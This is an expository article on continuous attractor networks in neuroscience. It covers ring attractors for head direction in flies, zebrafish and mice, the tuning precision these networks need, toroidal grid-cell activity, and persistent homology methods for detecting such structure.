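The bump's wandering also correlates the firing of pairs of cells. When the bump moves clockwise, cells on its clockwise side fire more and cells on the other side fire less. Ben-Yishai and colleagues calculated that two cells with preferred angles 20 degrees apart should fluctuate together when the bump's peak lies to one side of both, and in opposite directions when it lies between them, even though the cells excite each other.

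### Fine-tuning

A harder problem is that the eigenvalue is zero only if feedback exactly balances decay. Hansel and Sompolinsky concede that their continuum of states is sensitive to irregularities, such as an uneven distribution of preferred headings. Biological synapses are irregular and change constantly, so critics doubt that any brain could maintain a continuous attractor.

The symmetry argument assumes that cells cover the circle continuously. With only a few cells, most choices of weights let the bump rest at only a few headings. But Noorman and colleagues, motivated by the fruit fly's small compass circuit, showed that in a ring of N threshold-linear neurons, N − 3 particular values of J₁ make every heading an equilibrium, so four neurons are enough. For six neurons the values are 12, 4 and 2.4, and J₁ = 4 works for every even N.

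When J₁ = 4, half the cells are active. The squares of cos(θⱼ − ψ) over those cells sum to N/4 wherever the bump is, so the feedback sustains the bump exactly. As the bump moves, one cell becomes inactive just as another becomes active. Between these switches, the set of active cells is fixed, so the network is linear and its stable states form a line segment. These segments join end to end to form the ring. For six neurons, the ring is a hexagon, which has the same topology as a circle.

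But the tuning has to be precise. If J₁ is 3.96 in the six-neuron ring instead of 4, Noorman and colleagues' formulas imply that only six headings are stable. With τ = 10 milliseconds, the bump slides towards the nearest of them with a time constant of about one second. It gets stuck during turns slower than about 30 degrees per second, and at 90 degrees per second it moves in jerks, with its slowest speed about half its fastest. The tolerance around a given value of J₁ grows in proportion to N, so larger networks need less exact tuning. The result therefore removes the objection about size but makes the objection about precision worse. Noorman and colleagues don't claim that the fly tunes its synapses this finely.

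Ságodi and colleagues tested the need for precision by adding a random number with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight in an exact six-neuron ring. The ring of equilibria broke up into between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points, half of them stable. But the loop itself remained, and activity still converged on it quickly, then moved slowly along it towards the nearest stable point.

They explain this with a theorem on persistent manifolds. A small error in the weights creates a slow flow along the ring, where there was previously no motion. The speed and direction of this flow vary with the heading. Stable points form where the flow converges from both sides and unstable points where it diverges, and the two kinds must alternate around the loop. If the flow never reverses, the state keeps circulating. In either case, the theorem guarantees that a loop of nearly the same shape persists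 and still attracts nearby states, provided that the error is small enough and that, before the error, states moved towards the loop much faster than along it. In the examples above, a bump regains its shape in about 20 milliseconds, while a 1% error in J₁ takes about a second to move it.

The memory error, averaged over starting headings, is then at most the elapsed time multiplied by the fastest drift speed on the loop. If the drift never exceeds half a degree per second, the error after 10 seconds is at most 5 degrees, which may be good enough for an animal that sees a landmark every few seconds. Over much longer times, this bound is no longer useful, and the error depends on the spacing of the stable points. With six evenly spaced stable points, the error can reach 30 degrees.

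Ságodi and colleagues also trained recurrent networks to remember or update an angle. All the successful networks had a slow manifold with the same topology as the variable, usually a ring with alternating stable and unstable points. Some were about equally accurate over the 256 time steps of training but differed widely after that. Training with noise favours solutions that attract nearby states, so some agreement between the networks is expected. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) suggests that architecture matters as well. In that study, networks that divide each unit's response by pooled activity learned to hold an angle with very little drift, at most 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ in the model's units.

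The theorem greatly relaxes the requirement on the weights, from perfect to close enough, but it does not explain how a brain keeps them close enough. Hansel and Sompolinsky suspected that this would require some form of learning, and Barry and Burgess mention landmarks and angular velocity signals as possible sources of calibration.

### Lines, planes, points and slow decay

A ring suits an angle because an angle returns to its starting value after a full turn. A line attractor holds a variable with a minimum and a maximum, such as eye position, and a plane attractor holds two variables at once. A network with several point attractors, which are isolated stable states, can store which of several categories occurred. It resists noise in every direction, but it can't hold values in between because it settles into the nearest state.

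Ságodi and colleagues give a line attractor of two neurons that inhibit each other, with time measured in units of τ:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊

While both neurons are active, the sum x₁ + x₂ settles at 1 with an eigenvalue of −2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ stays constant, so it serves as the memory. If the inhibition is 1% too weak, the difference decays with a time constant of 100τ, or one second, and the network has a single point attractor where the two rates are equal. If the inhibition is 1% too strong, the difference grows until one neuron is almost silent, and the network stores only which neuron had the higher rate.

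When inhibition is weak, the memory fades. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) contrasts such a system, in which the effect of every perturbation eventually disappears, with a continuous attractor, in which the effect of a perturbation along the manifold lasts indefinitely. Over a tenth of a second the two are hard to tell apart, because the fading memory still keeps 90% of the initial difference.

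Longer delays make these kinds of memory easier to tell apart, because their errors differ. In a fading memory, the stored value moves towards the same resting state on every trial, so the average shifts. In an exact continuous attractor with noise, the average stays where it was and the spread across trials grows. In a ring that has broken into fixed points, the stored headings gather around a few preferred directions.

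## Evidence for ring attractors in flies, fish and rodents

Cells that merely inherit their tuning to heading also trace a ring, so to show that a ring attractor is at work, experimenters have to remove the input, make two inputs conflict, or change the activity directly. The model in the previous section makes five predictions for such tests:

- The network holds one bump at a time, so if two places on the ring compete, one suppresses the other.
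- The bump outlasts its input and doesn't slide to a default heading.
- Any two cells keep the same relation in every state. If their preferred headings are 20 degrees apart in the light, they stay 20 degrees apart in the dark, in a new room and during sleep.
- After an off-manifold perturbation the bump regains its normal shape, and after an on-manifold perturbation it stays near the new heading.
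- The wiring matches the tuning. One cell's influence on another depends on the difference between their preferred headings, and the cells that respond to turning have connections displaced to one side.

A population that merely copies the activity of an attractor elsewhere in the brain would also pass most of these tests. To locate the attractor, researchers must examine the wiring or perturb the cells directly.

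### A compass visible under the microscope

The ellipsoid body is a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the fruit fly's brain. The fly's compass neurons (E-PG neurons) each extend dendrites into one of 16 wedges of the doughnut, and neighbouring wedges correspond to neighbouring headings. The bump of activity can therefore be seen directly under a microscope, as a bright patch on a ring.

In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a ball floating on air. Its turns on the ball rotated a scene on a surrounding screen, and a calcium indicator showed which wedges were active. With a single bright stripe on the screen, one bump of activity, about 82 degrees wide at half its height, moved around the ellipsoid body as the fly turned. A scene with many features also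 produced a single bump, 85 degrees wide, whereas a map of visual features would have had several active places. With two identical stripes, the bump followed one of them and occasionally switched to the other.

In complete darkness, the bump still followed the fly's turns, with an error that grew over time. To test whether the bump persisted when the flies stood still in the dark, Seelig and Jayaraman compared its position before and after 499 pauses in 11 flies. The pauses lasted 6.7 seconds on average and sometimes more than 30, about a hundred times longer than the slow decay of the calcium indicator could explain. When they plotted the heading after each pause against the heading before it, the slope was 0.96. The slope would be 1 if the bump kept its heading on average, and 0 if it always ended up at the same one. The change in heading still varied widely between pauses, with a standard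 deviation of about 44 degrees.

The bump also failed to follow very small or slow turns, as it would in a ring with slightly wrong weights. Noorman and colleagues looked for this problem in their own recordings of flies walking in darkness. The bump did not gather at particular headings when the flies stopped, and its speed relative to the fly's was consistent around the ring, with no apparent failure at low speeds. They describe this as the system's peak performance, seen in several flies. Some of the variation between flies may come from walking on a ball. In the best flies, then, the bump behaves more as it would in an exact ring than in one with slightly wrong weights, but noise could be hiding weak preferences for certain headings.

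Seelig and Jayaraman acknowledged that single neurons can also stay active through their own internal chemistry, so persistence alone does not prove that the cells sustain one another. To test the network explanation, researchers had to create a bump that the fly's senses had not produced.

### Writing a new heading with light

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used optogenetics, in which light activates neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein. The flies were tethered and beating their wings in front of a screen. In 13 flies, they removed the visual stripe and aimed a laser at one of eight places on the ellipsoid body for about a second. A new bump of activity formed there, and the old one declined and disappeared.

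When the laser turned off, the new bump's height settled at the level that a visual stimulus normally evokes, and the bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. The excess activity disappeared while the imposed heading remained, as predicted for pushes off the manifold and along it. The result also shows that the compass neurons are part of the circuit that stores the heading. If they only displayed a heading stored elsewhere, the original bump should have come back.

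Alternatively, the old bump might have disappeared because strong activity in one place blocked the sensory input to the other compass neurons, without any competition between the neurons themselves. To check, Kim and colleagues stimulated two places at once, one at fixed power and one at increasing power. Once the increasing power passed some threshold, the bump it produced always suppressed the other, even though the laser was still driving both. The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) quotes Jayaraman, the senior researcher, calling the system the "clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor".

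A winner-take-all network, which is simpler than a ring attractor, could also enforce a single bump. Each cell inhibits all the others until only the most active one keeps firing, but there are no links specific to cells with neighbouring headings. Noise should therefore sometimes make the bump vanish and reappear at a distant heading. In the experiment, the bump drifted gradually through adjacent wedges, as expected of a ring attractor.

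When tethered flies flew in darkness, the bump persisted but seldom followed their turns. Kim and colleagues suspect that the tether deprived the flies of feedback from the halteres, small organs that sense rotation. Whatever the cause, the bump can persist when updating fails, which supports the model's division between a ring that holds the angle and other cells that shift it.

Kim and colleagues also used the laser to test what kind of ring network the fly has. They compared the cosine-shaped connections of the previous section with a "local" network, which has narrow excitation between neighbours and uniform inhibition elsewhere. Both networks can hold a bump 90 degrees wide, and in both, a strong enough new input makes the bump jump instead of slide. The cosine network needs a stronger input for a longer jump, while the local network needs the same strength at any distance. The laser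 power needed did not differ significantly between jumps of 90 and 180 degrees (p = 0.10), which is weak evidence on its own because a small sample can miss a difference. But the inputs that caused jumps were also weaker than the cosine network required, and close to the strength expected for the local network.

### The cells that turn the bump

In the fly, P-EN neurons correspond to the model's shifter cells. They receive input in the protocerebral bridge, a handlebar-shaped structure where the compass neurons send their output, and project back to the ellipsoid body. Projections from the left half of the bridge are shifted clockwise relative to the compass neurons that share their part of the bridge, and those from the right half are shifted counterclockwise. When the fly turns left, the P-EN neurons from the left half should fire faster and move the bump clockwise, which keeps it aligned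 with the surroundings.

Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, tested each step of this loop. They recorded from 12 single P-EN neurons and found that cells on the right fired faster during right turns and cells on the left during left turns. Firing rates differed by an average of 5.6 spikes per second between fast turns in the two directions. The cells also responded to heading, so they carried a copy of the bump. Their spikes came about 120 milliseconds after the peak of a turn, so they were responding to turns rather than causing them. In dissected brains, activating P-EN neurons with light reliably excited the compass neurons. In the reverse direction, weak stimulation of the compass neurons sometimes excited the P-EN neurons, sometimes inhibited them and sometimes had no effect.

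If P-EN neurons pull the bump, their activity should run ahead of it. Turner-Evans and colleagues imaged P-EN and compass neurons simultaneously, using indicators of different colours. In the ellipsoid body, the two bumps were less than 6 degrees apart at turning speeds below 30 degrees per second, but the P-EN bump led by about 21 degrees at 150 to 180 degrees per second. When the researchers swapped the colours, the lead shrank to 7 degrees, presumably because the red indicator responds at a different speed, so it is more certain that the P-EN bump leads than by how much. In the bridge, the P-EN bump trailed the compass bump by the equivalent of up to 45 degrees. The simple model didn't predict this lag, which may reflect neural delays or connections that the model omits.

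The timing fits the model, but showing that the bump depends on these cells requires perturbing them. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) reports that the heading signal cannot track the fly properly in the dark without the shifting neurons, and that stimulating these neurons moves the signal in a predictable direction. *Coordination through Inhibition* tested orientation memory in freely moving flies and found that disrupting the cells that stabilise the bump impaired this memory differently from disrupting the cells that move it.

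### From anatomy to a wiring diagram

Before anyone had mapped the individual synapses, Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, asked whether the known anatomy was enough to produce a ring attractor. They used a catalogue of cell shapes in the bridge to build a network of 60 model neurons with generic electrical properties, assuming a synapse wherever one cell's output branches shared a compartment with another's input branches. The network held a single bump in the dark, and when given two competing stimuli, it locked onto one and occasionally switched between them. These behaviours persisted across wide changes in synaptic strength, so they seem to follow more from the circuit's layout than from fine detail.

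Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021) later used electron microscopy to observe synapses that earlier models had assumed. In *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs suitable for flexible navigation and context-dependent action selection*, they traced the connections of this region in a single fly. The wiring diagram, or connectome, contains the displaced loops between compass and P-EN neurons. It also includes inhibitory Δ7 neurons, which spread across the bridge and connect most strongly to cells with roughly opposite headings. Their pattern of connections is close to a cosine, so the real circuit has features of both networks that Kim and colleagues compared.

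A connectome shows which cells form synapses with each other and how many, but it does not directly show how strong a synapse is or how the receiving cell responds. Physiological experiments in the fly supply much of this missing information. The fly is therefore the strongest case. It has passed tests of all five predictions, although nobody has tested the fixed relations between its compass cells as widely as in mice, where recordings extend into sleep.

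### The zebrafish ring

Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues (2023), in *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, found a similar ring in a vertebrate by imaging the brains of larval zebrafish. The ring is a group of neurons in the front of the hindbrain, where each neuron's position matches its preferred heading. A bump of activity shaped like a sine wave moved around the ring when the fish made swimming movements to the left or right, and stayed in place for many seconds between swims.

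The fish could not turn during imaging, so the bump was integrating the turns that the fish attempted. This rules out the vestibular organs as the source of the bump's movement and suggests that the circuit receives a copy of the motor command. Electron microscopy showed that the neurons extend branches into the interpeduncular nucleus, where they inhibit one another. The zebrafish work is therefore good evidence for a single persistent bump and for wiring that fits a ring attractor. The evidence that the bump recovers after a push is weaker, because Petrucco and colleagues did not overwrite the bump with light as Kim and colleagues did in flies.

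### Mice awake and asleep

In mammals, head-direction cells are harder to study together. Chen and colleagues place them in the lateral mammillary nuclei, at the base of the brain, and in connected parts of the thalamus; others lie in the cortex. Kakaria and de Bivort point out that these cells are spread over large areas and not arranged by preferred heading. An experimenter therefore can't create a bump by shining light on one spot. Recording during sleep is another way to separate the network from its input, since the head is still and the eyes are closed.

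Peyrache, Lacroix and colleagues (2015), in *Internally organized mechanisms of the head direction sense*, recorded groups of head-direction cells in the thalamus and the postsubiculum, a cortical area, while mice moved around and then slept. Cells that fired together when the mouse was awake also fired together during sleep, and cells with opposite preferred headings still tended not to fire together. The sleeping brain thus kept a bump of activity, about 60 degrees wide, that moved even though the head was still. The bump moved at about the same speed during REM sleep as in waking, and about ten times faster during slow-wave sleep.

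Pairwise comparisons like these use each cell's preferred heading, which the experimenter gets from the animal's behaviour. In *The intrinsic attractor manifold and population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit*, Chaudhuri, Gerçek and colleagues (2019) instead plotted the thalamic cells' joint activity in state space, without using preferred headings. They confirmed with persistent homology (a method for counting loops) that the points formed one ring, then fitted a closed curve through them. Distance along the curve gave an angle. Once they had chosen a zero point and a direction, this angle matched the mouse's measured heading, which they had not used to fit the curve.

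The same ring appeared in REM sleep. When activity strayed from the ring, it tended to flow back. This supports the fourth prediction, but less strongly than the fly evidence does, because the researchers observed these departures and did not cause them. In slow-wave sleep, activity no longer stayed on the one-dimensional ring. This need not contradict Peyrache and colleagues, because correlations between pairs of cells are averages over time and can survive the large swings in total activity that can move the state on and off the ring during slow-wave sleep. But it does mean that the claim that the ring stays the same across states should be limited to waking and REM sleep.

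Population activity can leave the simple ring in awake mice too. In *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*, Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues (2023) imaged thalamic head-direction cells while rotating a visual landmark. The bump realigned with the landmark, but activity also varied along a second dimension, which they call network gain, that reflects the overall level of activity. Gain predicted how fast the bump would realign. Some link is expected, because the bump's height also affects the speed of correction in the previous section's equations. But in the dark, the gain also retained a trace of where the landmark had been. In the basic model, a change in the bump's height fades within tens of milliseconds, so something beyond the basic ring must maintain this trace.

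Ajabi and colleagues also found that the bump returned to its earlier alignment after a brief exposure to a rotated landmark, but not after a longer one. If the landmark had been rotating continuously, the bump kept rotating after the lights went out. The mouse's brain had apparently recalibrated the signal that converts head turns into movement of the bump. These results are compatible with fixed relations between cells, because the whole ring can change its alignment with the world without any cell changing its place on the ring.

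### A ring without recurrent excitation

The mouse data are good evidence that the mammalian brain contains a ring attractor, but they do not show that it is in the thalamus. The bump in the thalamic cells could come from an upstream area, even during sleep. In 2017 the Simons Foundation wrote that there was no definitive evidence of where the cells of a ring attractor would be in the rat. Noorman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no one had yet been able to measure the pattern of connections between mammalian head-direction cells.

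The known anatomy of the rodent head direction system fits the textbook model badly, because that model relies on cells with similar headings exciting one another. The rodent signal most likely originates in a loop between the lateral mammillary nucleus and the dorsal tegmental nucleus, a mostly inhibitory region of the brainstem, and this loop has few local excitatory connections. Song and Wang (2005), in *Angular path integration by moving "hill of activity"*, showed in a simulation that such a loop could still act as a ring attractor. Their model has one excitatory and two inhibitory populations, with no connections between the excitatory cells. A uniform external input drives all the excitatory cells, and inhibition silences those far from the current heading, leaving a bump of active cells. When the animal turns, unequal activity in the two inhibitory populations moves the bump.

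The equations of the previous section show why the states alone can't distinguish this design from the usual one. The worked example there had J₁ = 4 and J₀ = −2, so cells with similar headings excited one another. If we change J₀ to −4, the weight between two cells is

Wᵢⱼ = −4 [1 − cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)] / N

This is zero for cells with the same preferred heading and negative for every other pair, so no cell excites another. The bump keeps its width but is half as high, and doubling the constant input I restores its height. The two networks then have exactly the same ring of states, tuning curves and principal components, but they respond differently to an off-manifold perturbation. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the slowest part of the recovery takes about 14 milliseconds in the inhibitory network and 18 in the original one, a difference that would be very hard to detect in an animal.

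In both networks, a cell's drive is highest when its preferred heading matches the bump's and falls as the difference grows. This can happen because nearby cells excite it more or inhibit it less. The zebrafish circuit appears to use the inhibitory route, while the fly combines excitatory loops with broad inhibition. Compass circuits also differ among insects. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* simulated those of the fruit fly and the locust, and both held a bump. Three seconds after the input ended, the bump in each model had settled near one of a few stable headings. It stayed closer to these headings in the locust model, which was more robust to noise.

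## The torus in grid cells and the topological method that found it

Grid cells encode an animal's position. Unlike head direction, position on a flat floor doesn't loop back on itself, but the cells' joint activity loops back in two directions.

### A tile that repeats

Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that exchanges signals with the hippocampus. Each cell fires at many places in an environment, and these places form a triangular lattice across the floor. The cells are grouped into modules, and a rodent has between 4 and 10 of them, according to Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in their offsets. The spacing grows by a roughly constant ratio from one module to the next.

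Suppose a module has a spacing of 80 centimetres. Let **a** and **b** be two steps of that length, 60 degrees apart, that each lead from one of a cell's firing fields to a neighbouring one. We can write any position on the floor as

**x** = u **a** + v **b**

A cell's map repeats whenever u or v increases by one. All the cells in the module share the lattice, so the population's activity repeats too. It depends only on the fractional parts of u and v, which give the animal's position within one rhombic tile with 80-centimetre sides. A square box 1.5 metres wide has about the area of four such tiles.

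An animal that walks off the right edge of one tile enters the next tile at its left edge. The population is in the same state at both edges, so the two edges are a single line in state space. Gluing them together turns the tile into a tube. The top and bottom edges also match, and gluing them joins the ends of the tube to make a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Two angles, φ₁ = 360u and φ₂ = 360v degrees, specify a position on it. The cells' offsets must be spread over the tile, or two different positions in it might produce the same state.

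The torus has an intrinsic dimension of two, but it needs more dimensions than that to fit without crossing itself. The simplest map with fields on a triangular lattice is a sum of three waves:

f = c + cos φ₁ + cos φ₂ + cos(φ₁ + φ₂)

As on the head-direction ring, each wave contributes two principal components, so the three waves give the torus an embedding dimension of six. Sharper firing fields would add more waves and raise the embedding dimension.

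Grid cell activity forms a torus even though the space the cells encode is not toroidal. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with bat neurons that encode the pitch and compass direction of the head. Those two angles together form a torus, so the neurons' torus matches what they encode. But the derivation above relies only on the grid cells' maps, so any population whose maps share a lattice will produce a torus as the animal explores, whether or not the cells are connected to each other.

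Repeating maps may allow grid cells to cover a large range. A single module's activity is the same in every tile, so distinguishing the tiles takes several modules. In one dimension, if one module repeats every 30 centimetres and another every 40, their combined activity repeats only every 120 centimetres. Adding a module with a period of 50 extends the range to six metres. If each cell fired at just one place, the population would need new cells for every new stretch of floor. Kang and colleagues cite several theoretical studies in which periodic codes outperform non-periodic ones. But small errors can have large effects. With periods of 30 and 40, a 10-centimetre error in the second module alone changes the combination for 0 centimetres into the one for 90, so each module has to keep its phase accurate.

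### An attractor in two dimensions

A ring attractor holds one angle, and a grid module would need to hold two. Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, simulated a sheet of 128 by 128 neurons in which each neuron receives inhibition from a ring of surrounding neurons and excitation from outside the network. As in the ring model, uniform activity is unstable when the connections are strong enough, and it breaks up into blobs of active neurons arranged in a triangular pattern. The pattern can rest anywhere on the sheet, and shifting it by one blob spacing reproduces it, so the stable states form a torus.

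To make the pattern follow the animal, Burak and Fiete used a two-dimensional version of the shifter cells' displaced connections. Each neuron pushes the pattern across the sheet in one direction. It receives input from the head-direction cells for that direction, and this input increases with running speed. A neuron fires each time a blob passes over it, so it fires at regularly spaced places on the floor.

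Without noise, the network tracked a rat's position from its recorded velocity for 20 minutes and about 260 metres, with a final error of less than 15 centimetres, compared with a grid spacing of about 48 centimetres. When Burak and Fiete added variable spiking and tried a range of network sizes, the networks kept track for 10 to 100 metres, or 1 to 10 minutes. They also considered models in which each cell makes its own grid pattern from the interference of two oscillations. Those models would lose track within about a second, because the real rhythm in the entorhinal cortex slips by half a cycle in fewer than ten cycles.

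This simulation connected neurons at opposite edges of the sheet, so the wiring itself formed a torus. A sheet with free edges could also work, but only if the external input faded gradually towards the edges. A toroidal set of states is therefore compatible with more than one wiring diagram.

If a module is an attractor of this kind, its activity should stay on the same torus, with each cell in its usual place, even when the animal isn't moving through a room. To test this, researchers need a way to recognise a torus in a cloud of points.

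### Counting holes

Persistent homology counts holes, so it can tell a ring from a filled disc, which PCA can't. The method places a small ball around every data point and grows all the balls at the same rate. As the balls overlap, they merge, and a chain of them may close around an empty region, forming a loop. The loop disappears when the balls have grown enough to fill the region. A bar records the range of ball sizes over which the loop existed, and the set of all such bars is called the barcode. Long bars suggest real features of the shape, while short ones usually come from noise and gaps between samples.

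Exact balls take a lot of computation, so software usually works from the distances between pairs of points. It links two points once the distance between them is at most a threshold r, and it fills in a triangle once all three corners are linked. It fills in tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents by the same rule. Suppose 12 points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Two points k steps apart around the circle are at a distance of 2 sin(15k°), so the possible distances are 0.52, 1.00, 1.41, 1.73, 1.93 and 2.00.

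- Below r = 0.52 there are no links, and each point is a separate piece.
- At 0.52 neighbouring points link up. The 12 pieces become one, and a loop appears.
- At 1.00 and 1.41 more links form, but the triangles they create only thicken the rim.
- At 1.73 points four steps apart link up. Three of them make an equilateral triangle that contains the centre, and filling it closes the loop.

The loop's bar therefore runs from 0.52 to 1.73, a lifetime of 1.21. The shortcut closes the loop slightly early, because real balls would not cover the centre until their radius reached 1, which corresponds to a distance of 2.

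A single stray point can greatly shorten a loop's lifetime. If we add one at the centre of the circle, at a distance of 1 from all the others, it links to every point on the rim at r = 1.00, and the triangles around it fill the disc. The loop's lifetime falls from 1.21 to 0.48. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn, 2024) lists outliers, uneven sampling and recordings that mix different populations among the method's weaknesses.

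Holes also exist in other dimensions. A separate piece counts as a zero-dimensional hole, a loop as a one-dimensional hole, and a cavity, such as the inside of a hollow ball, as a two-dimensional hole. A torus has two loops, one around the tube and one around the hole in the middle, and one cavity, which is the space inside the tube.

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
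| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hollow sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Three-dimensional torus | 1 | 3 | 3 |

These counts don't fully determine the shape. For example, a hollow sphere with two rings attached has the same counts as a torus. Additional checks can exclude such cases. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (Benas, Fernandez and Kropff, 2024) uses a theorem that the counts do determine a surface's topology if the surface is two-dimensional everywhere, has no edges or crossings, and has two distinct sides.

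Another check is to put coordinates on the shape. Persistent cohomology, the dual form of the method, produces the same bars, but for each loop it also gives a rule that assigns an angle to every data point. In the example above, we can give one link of the ring the value 1 and the other 11 links the value 0, so the total around the loop is one full turn. A least-squares calculation then spreads this turn as evenly as possible, which gives each link 1/12 of a turn. Adding up the values from link to link places the points at 0, 30, 60 degrees and so on. For a torus, the two loops give each point two angles. Researchers can then find where on the torus each cell fires without using the animal's position.

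### Six modules in three rats

Gardner and colleagues implanted high-density electrode probes in three rats and recorded 7,671 cells over four sessions. They grouped the cells by the similarity of their spatial maps and found six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. Some of the grid cells were conjunctive, meaning they respond to head direction as well as position. Head direction is a third circular variable that could distort the torus, so the main analysis used only the remaining "pure" grid cells.

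The rats foraged for crumbs in a square box 1.5 metres wide. For each module, the researchers smoothed the spikes over time and kept the 15,000 moments with the highest total activity. They reduced these to six principal components and thinned them to 1,200 points. Each of the six barcodes had four long-lived bars, one for a connected piece, two for loops and one for a cavity. To test whether this could happen by chance, the researchers shifted each cell's spikes in time by a random amount, which preserves the cell's firing pattern but destroys its relation to the other cells. In 1,000 such shuffles, no bar lasted as long as the four from the real data.

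Six components agree with the three waves in the derivation. But Gardner and colleagues needed the reduction to demonstrate the torus firmly, and they justified it partly by showing that the animal's position explained the later components poorly. The analysis of the states was therefore less independent of the spatial maps than the barcode alone might suggest. (They also drew the torus in three dimensions with UMAP, a method covered in a later section, but did not use the picture to establish the topology.)

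The comparison with shuffled data is also quite lenient, because it rules out only a torus that arises by chance among unrelated cells. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that statistical tests for barcodes are not yet well established. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) reanalysed the same recordings in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, scoring from 0 to 1 how clearly the two longest loops and the longest cavity stand out from the other bars. Five of the modules scored above 0.6 for both loops and cavity in at least one recording, although one of the five fell to 0.45 and 0.56 on a second day. The sixth module, from the third rat, scored 0.60 for its loops but only 0.34 for its cavity, so its torus is doubtful.

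Its size may be part of the reason. In simulations by Kang and colleagues, about 20 idealised grid cells were enough to detect the two loops reliably, but realistic variability in spiking raised the number to about 80. They expect real recordings to need more. The doubtful module had 73 pure grid cells in the box, but another module scored above 0.6 with only 65, so the number of cells can't be the whole explanation.

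Finding a torus in the open box mostly confirms the derivation, since the cells' maps already shared a lattice. Gardner and colleagues learned more from an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the firing fields of individual cells no longer formed a regular lattice but the population's states still formed a torus. The researchers gave each cell a position on the torus, at the centre of the region where it fired, and compared these positions between the two environments. They differed by an average of 31.5 degrees, out of a possible 255, compared with 135.8 degrees when the researchers shuffled the cells' identities. Part of the 31.5-degree difference came from fitting the coordinates separately in each environment, and it fell to 16 degrees when the researchers used one set of coordinates for both.

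In five of the six modules, position on the torus also predicted the cells' firing better than the rat's physical position did. For a fair comparison, the researchers fitted the coordinates in the other environment and left out the cell they were testing. They conclude that the distortion occurs in the mapping from the floor to the torus, while the relations between cells stay fixed. di Sarra and colleagues point out that the wheel track contains circles, which might add loops to a barcode. But those circles wouldn't explain why each cell kept the position on the torus that it had in the box.

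When the rats slept in a small box, the torus appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. In those modules, the cells kept nearly the same positions as in waking, with average differences of 31.5 degrees in REM sleep and 29.8 degrees in slow-wave sleep. The doubtful module had no detectable torus in either kind of sleep, and another had none in slow-wave sleep. To look for subgroups within that second module, Gardner and colleagues sorted all the grid cells by the timing of their spikes, and they found a torus in the 69 cells that tended to fire in bursts. They made this division after finding no torus in the whole module, which weakens it as evidence, although the sorting did not use the torus or the maps.

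Finding the torus in slow-wave sleep seems to conflict with the results from mice, whose head-direction cell activity left the ring in that state. One likely reason for the difference is that Gardner and colleagues kept only the most active moments, which excluded the near-silent periods common in slow-wave sleep. Hermansen and colleagues later recovered a ring in slow-wave sleep from one of the mice that Peyrache and colleagues had recorded, after grouping its head-direction cells and removing outlying moments. How clearly a manifold appears in slow-wave sleep therefore depends partly on how researchers select the data.

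### A torus on a running wheel

A head-fixed mouse running on a wheel doesn't explore a floor, so researchers can't map its grid cells' firing in two dimensions. Hermansen and colleagues looked for a torus by grouping entorhinal cells according to correlations in their activity over time, without using position, and applying persistent cohomology to each group.

One group of 211 cells traced a torus both when the mouse foraged in an open box and when it ran on the wheel, and each cell kept its position on the torus. Other mice ran along a virtual track, and in one session three groups of 25, 49 and 65 cells each traced a separate torus. The state moved over these tori mostly in one direction, as expected from a mouse running straight ahead, but it still appeared to visit every region. A straight path can do this because it wraps around the torus and usually comes back slightly to one side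 of where it passed before.

The relation between the torus and the track was much less stable than the relations between the cells. It occasionally drifted or jumped while the scene stayed the same. The alignment quickly disappeared when the experimenters reduced the scene's contrast, and it returned when they restored the contrast. They also slowed the scene relative to the wheel, so that the mouse had to run further to cover the same length of track. At the strongest setting, the path across the torus became longer in 14 of 15 groups. The cells' activity therefore depended partly on the mouse's own movement as well as on the visual scene.

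Across 118 further recordings, the researchers found 17 more groups with these properties. They classified a group as a grid module only if its cells' firing matched the pattern expected on a hexagonal torus, so this count can't show how often grid modules lack that structure. Cells in the same group also kept their positions on the torus across conditions, including darkness, which is stronger evidence because the selection did not guarantee it.

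Hermansen and colleagues also analyzed recordings from one of Gardner and colleagues' rats and isolated a group of 75 conjunctive cells. The group's barcode contained three loops. One followed the rat's head direction, and the other two followed its position on the lattice. Kang and colleagues had already found the same three loops in simulated conjunctive cells. They had also found the three cavities of a three-dimensional torus, which are much harder to detect in a group of this size.

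### Can unconnected cells produce the torus?

The main alternative to an attractor is a feedforward model, in which each grid cell builds its map from inputs that already carry information about position, possibly from place cells in the hippocampus. Place cells change their relations to one another between environments and between waking and sleep, so grid cells that depended on them should do the same. Gardner and colleagues found that grid cells instead keep their relations, and argue that only attractor models predict this. They accept that feedforward mechanisms may operate alongside an attractor, and may be the main source of grid patterns early in development, before the recurrent connections have matured.

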